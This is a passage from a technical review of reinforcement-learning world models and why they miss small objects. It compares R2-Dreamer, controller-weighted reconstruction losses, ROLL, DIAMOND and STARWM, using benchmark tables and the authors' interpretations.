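The baselines included DreamerV3 and three agents that have no decoder and rely on random image shifts: DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer that matches shifted copies of an image; TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model; and DrQ-v2, which has no world model. Morihira and colleagues plot learning curves over five random seeds and report that R2-Dreamer substantially outperformed the baselines on DMC-Subtle. On 20 ordinary control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, R2-Dreamer only roughly matched the baselines, so its lead on DMC-Subtle seems to come from how it handles small objects.

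The researchers also covered parts of the image and measured how much the policy's output changed. In the reaching task, R2-Dreamer's policy responded mainly to the area around the target, while the other agents' responses were spread more widely. This fits the explanation, although the published pictures show only two starting positions.

Adding random shifts to R2-Dreamer helped slightly on the ordinary tasks but made it significantly worse on DMC-Subtle. Morihira and colleagues think the shifts distort fine details that the agent needs. Dreaming, by contrast, could not reach its small target without random crops, because it needed them to make its matching task harder. R2-Dreamer's second sum serves a similar purpose without altering the image. When an agent does not need the shifts, they may only blur the position of an object smaller than the shift.

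The other decoder-free agents, DreamerPro, TD-MPC2 and DrQ-v2, all use shifts, so the harm from shifts, and not their losses, may explain part of their low scores. Removing the shifts from DreamerPro would not fix the comparison, because its performance collapsed without them even on ordinary tasks. DreamerV3 reconstructs unshifted images, so it is the best comparison for judging the pixel loss. The comparison is still imperfect, because Morihira and colleagues ran the official DreamerV3 code but built R2-Dreamer on their own version of it.

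R2-Dreamer also trains faster. A million steps of the walking task took 4.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 7.0 hours for the researchers' own version of DreamerV3 and 10.4 hours for DreamerPro.

### Weighting errors by what the controller uses

A decoder can also learn to draw small objects if the loss gives errors in them more weight. DARLA's feature loss changed what counts as an error without reference to any task. Other researchers have used a trained controller to determine which pixels matter.

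Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to generate images of situations an agent handles badly. They trained a VAE with 100 latents on 10,000 frames from each Atari game. Their loss multiplies each pixel's squared error by how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the agent's policy. Another term compares the agent's output on the real frame with its output on the reconstruction.

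To test the VAE, they let the agent play while it received only the redrawn frames. These are the average scores over 20 runs:

| Frames the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Redrawn by a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Redrawn, with weighted errors | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Redrawn, with weighted errors and matched outputs | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the plain VAE mostly failed to capture the ball. Changing the loss restored the agent's full score with the same images and number of latents, which is strong evidence that the original loss gave the ball too little weight. The Q*bert result is less clear, since even the complete loss recovered less than half of the original score. The agent may have relied on details that the method didn't preserve.

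Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, used a similar loss for a different purpose. They wanted to prove that a controller with a camera behaves safely, so they replaced the camera with a network that generates the image from the true state. They weighted the pixels by how much the controller's action changed when a small patch covered each part of the image. They also penalised any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images.

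In the game MountainCar, weighting alone gave a mean squared image error of 0.0023 and an average action error of 0.248. Adding the action penalty raised the image error slightly, to 0.0029, but cut the action error to 0.018. In Pong, weighting alone raised the score only to 4. The penalty made little difference in a simulated braking task, where the action error was already low and fell only from 0.0259 to 0.0254.

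Geng and colleagues' network had no encoder or learned code. It received the exact state variables that determine the image, but in MountainCar it still produced images that the controller misread. A decoder can evidently get a detail wrong even when its input contains everything needed to reproduce it, so its images alone are a poor guide to what a code lacks.

Both methods need a controller that already responds to the right things. They are useful for examining a trained agent, but if the agent has never learned to track the ball, its actions can't train the decoder to draw it. The reconstructed images also become specific to one controller. When Geng and colleagues weighted the action penalty 100 times as heavily as the image loss, the actions were hardly better than with a weight of 1, while the image error rose to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its value without the penalty.

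### ROLL: a separate autoencoder for the object

In some robot tasks, the agent receives an image of the desired outcome instead of a reward. One such method, Skew-Fit, encodes the current image and the goal image with a beta-VAE and uses the negative squared distance between the two codes as the reward. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) found that this reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In a task that required pushing a puck around hurdles, Skew-Fit's policy moved the robot arm to its position in the goal image and often ignored the puck.

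ROLL adds a second VAE that encodes only the object. To isolate the object, Wang and colleagues recorded 2,000 images of the robot moving at random in an empty scene. They used these images to train a program that removes the static background and a network that removes the robot. What remains of a new image must be the object, so the second VAE encodes that, and its code supplies both the goal and the reward. The policy still receives the ordinary VAE's code for the current image.

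ROLL learned faster than Skew-Fit and ended with better results on four of five tasks. On the fifth, opening a door, the final results were similar. Distances in the object code tracked the object's real distance from its goal much better than distances in the whole-scene code did. When Wang and colleagues used the whole-scene code for the reward but kept the rest of ROLL, the policy could not learn the hurdle task.

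ROLL's policy pushed the puck to its goal, so the whole-scene code very likely contained the puck's position. Skew-Fit's failure therefore seems to come from its reward, which used a distance that depended far more on the arm than on the puck. The probing studies found the same problem in planners, which can fail to use a variable that a probe can easily decode. Giving the code more bits would not help in such cases.

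Isolating the object causes a problem when the arm hides it, because the second VAE then receives an empty picture. ROLL passes the object codes through a recurrent network and trains it to give the same output whether or not part of the object is hidden. With 85% of the puck's pixels removed, the network located the puck to within about 1 cm on average. The error was 2.2 cm without the occlusion training and 3.1 cm without the recurrent network.

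The method needs a static background and assumes that only the object matters for the goal. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a world model that receives features of selected objects and no image. Leaving out the object that the player controls lowered performance significantly, and tracking more objects generally helped. But including the brick wall in Breakout could lower performance, probably because the segmentation program treats the wall as a single object and is not sensitive to small changes in it.

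### DIAMOND: a world model without a compact code

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion for World Modeling* that compact discrete codes are risky because they may drop a small detail that changes the right action, such as a distant traffic light or pedestrian. Their agent, DIAMOND, has a world model that works directly on images, whereas the methods above change what a code contains.

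DIAMOND predicts frames using diffusion, a method that generates images by removing noise. During training, a network learns to recover the next frame from the last few frames, the actions and a copy of the next frame with random noise added. To predict a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in three steps. The policy trains on these predicted images with its own convolutional network.

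Alonso and colleagues tested DIAMOND on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 actions of experience in each. They compared it with other agents trained inside world models, including IRIS, DreamerV3 and STORM, which all compress images into discrete codes. They found DIAMOND particularly strong in Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner, where small details matter. The table also includes two games in which it did badly:

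| Game | IRIS | DreamerV3 | STORM | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 932 | 1,028 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 31 | 16 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 15,565 | 17,564 | 20,673 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | 303 | 165 | 288 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 12,250 | 13,540 | 4,702 |
| Mean over 26 games (human = 1) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.46 |

DIAMOND had the highest mean, but much of its lead came from a few games. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 0.641 for DIAMOND and 0.636 for STORM.

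To compare the predictions themselves, Alonso and colleagues trained DIAMOND and IRIS on the same 100,000 frames of expert play. In Asterix, IRIS drew an enemy as a reward in the next frame, then as an enemy again. In Road Runner, it made small rewards on the road appear and disappear. These errors involved only a few pixels, but they mislead a policy trained on such frames about what to collect and what to avoid. DIAMOND made none of these errors, even though it has fewer parameters. Both models work at 64 by 64 pixels, so image resolution can't explain the difference.

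DIAMOND still learns from squared pixel errors, so its success suggests that the compact codes lost detail because they had too few bits. But unlike IRIS, DIAMOND also gives its network the recent frames directly, so the network can copy details from them. Diffusion also makes the pixel error emphasise fine detail when the added noise is weak, because the large shapes are already visible in the input.

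Zhang's probes also complicate the explanation in Breakout, because they recover the ball's position from IRIS about as well as from DIAMOND. IRIS evidently encoded the ball's approximate position, and its visible errors in that game were in the bricks and the score. Enlarging IRIS's code and changing nothing else would better test whether it needed more bits. Alonso and colleagues note that more latents can reduce the loss of detail but require more computation.

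### Two shapes and half-sized robots

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) separates the three explanations most clearly. Its artificial environment has one large and one small shape in front of a video frame. The frame and both shapes' positions change at random at every step. Each shape's colour and form change only in response to the agent's actions, so a good world model should record these and can ignore the rest.

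They compared DreamerV3 with their own method, STARWM, which uses the same recurrent model. STARWM divides an intermediate layer of the encoder into an 8-by-8 grid and learns which squares to attend to by predicting actions and matching neighbouring frames. A decoder reconstructs those squares from the latent code. A separate code, which the policy never receives, represents the background.

DreamerV3's code recorded the positions of both shapes precisely, but probes could read the small shape's form from it with only 40% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. After 15 steps of prediction without new images, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. For STARWM, accuracy was about 99% at first and 92% after 15 steps.

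DreamerV3's encoder could therefore detect the small object. STARWM's result suggests that the image resolution and the recurrent model did not prevent it from also recording which shape the object was. The pixel loss is the best remaining explanation, because drawing a small object in the wrong place increases this loss more than drawing a square instead of a circle. Burgess and colleagues' model likewise transmitted position first and shape later.

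In related tests with a single shape, the researchers varied how much else changed in the image. On a plain background with the shape in a fixed place, DreamerV3 recorded its form perfectly. When the position varied, accuracy was 99.9% at first but fell to 68% after 15 predicted steps. With random video frames behind the shape, accuracy was 69% at first and 29% after 15 steps. A busy background can make an encoder lose an object it would otherwise keep.

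R2-Dreamer has trouble with some backgrounds too. Morihira and colleagues had suggested that it might ignore moving backgrounds, since it doesn't reconstruct pixels. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on reaching a target, R2-Dreamer scored 947 when a video played normally behind the arm and 66 when the background was a random frame at every step. DreamerV3 scored 881 and 450. This may be because R2-Dreamer treats features equally, so a feature that follows the random background counts as much as one that follows the target.

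STARWM had the opposite problem on this task, scoring 690 with random frames and 391 with ordinary video. The target doesn't respond to the agent's actions, and the video already helps to match neighbouring frames, so little in training pushed STARWM's attention to include the target. Also training the attention to predict reward raised the score with video to 789.

Zhang and colleagues also drew the cheetah and the two-legged walker at half their usual size, so that each covered a quarter of its former area. On a plain background, DreamerV3 and STARWM did about as well as before. With distracting backgrounds, DreamerV3, STARWM and R2-Dreamer all got worse. STARWM's walking score with random frames fell from about 850 to 350.

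Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to STARWM's 8-by-8 grid, which may be too coarse to locate a small body. But DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer also did worse, and they have no such grid, so the grid can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest a 16-by-16 grid but have not tested it. Running the half-sized tasks with that grid, and separately with larger images, would show how much of the drop comes from resolution. TaskSense's mask may also be too coarse for small objects, because it can only keep or darken squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and Islam and Huber did not test it with smaller objects.
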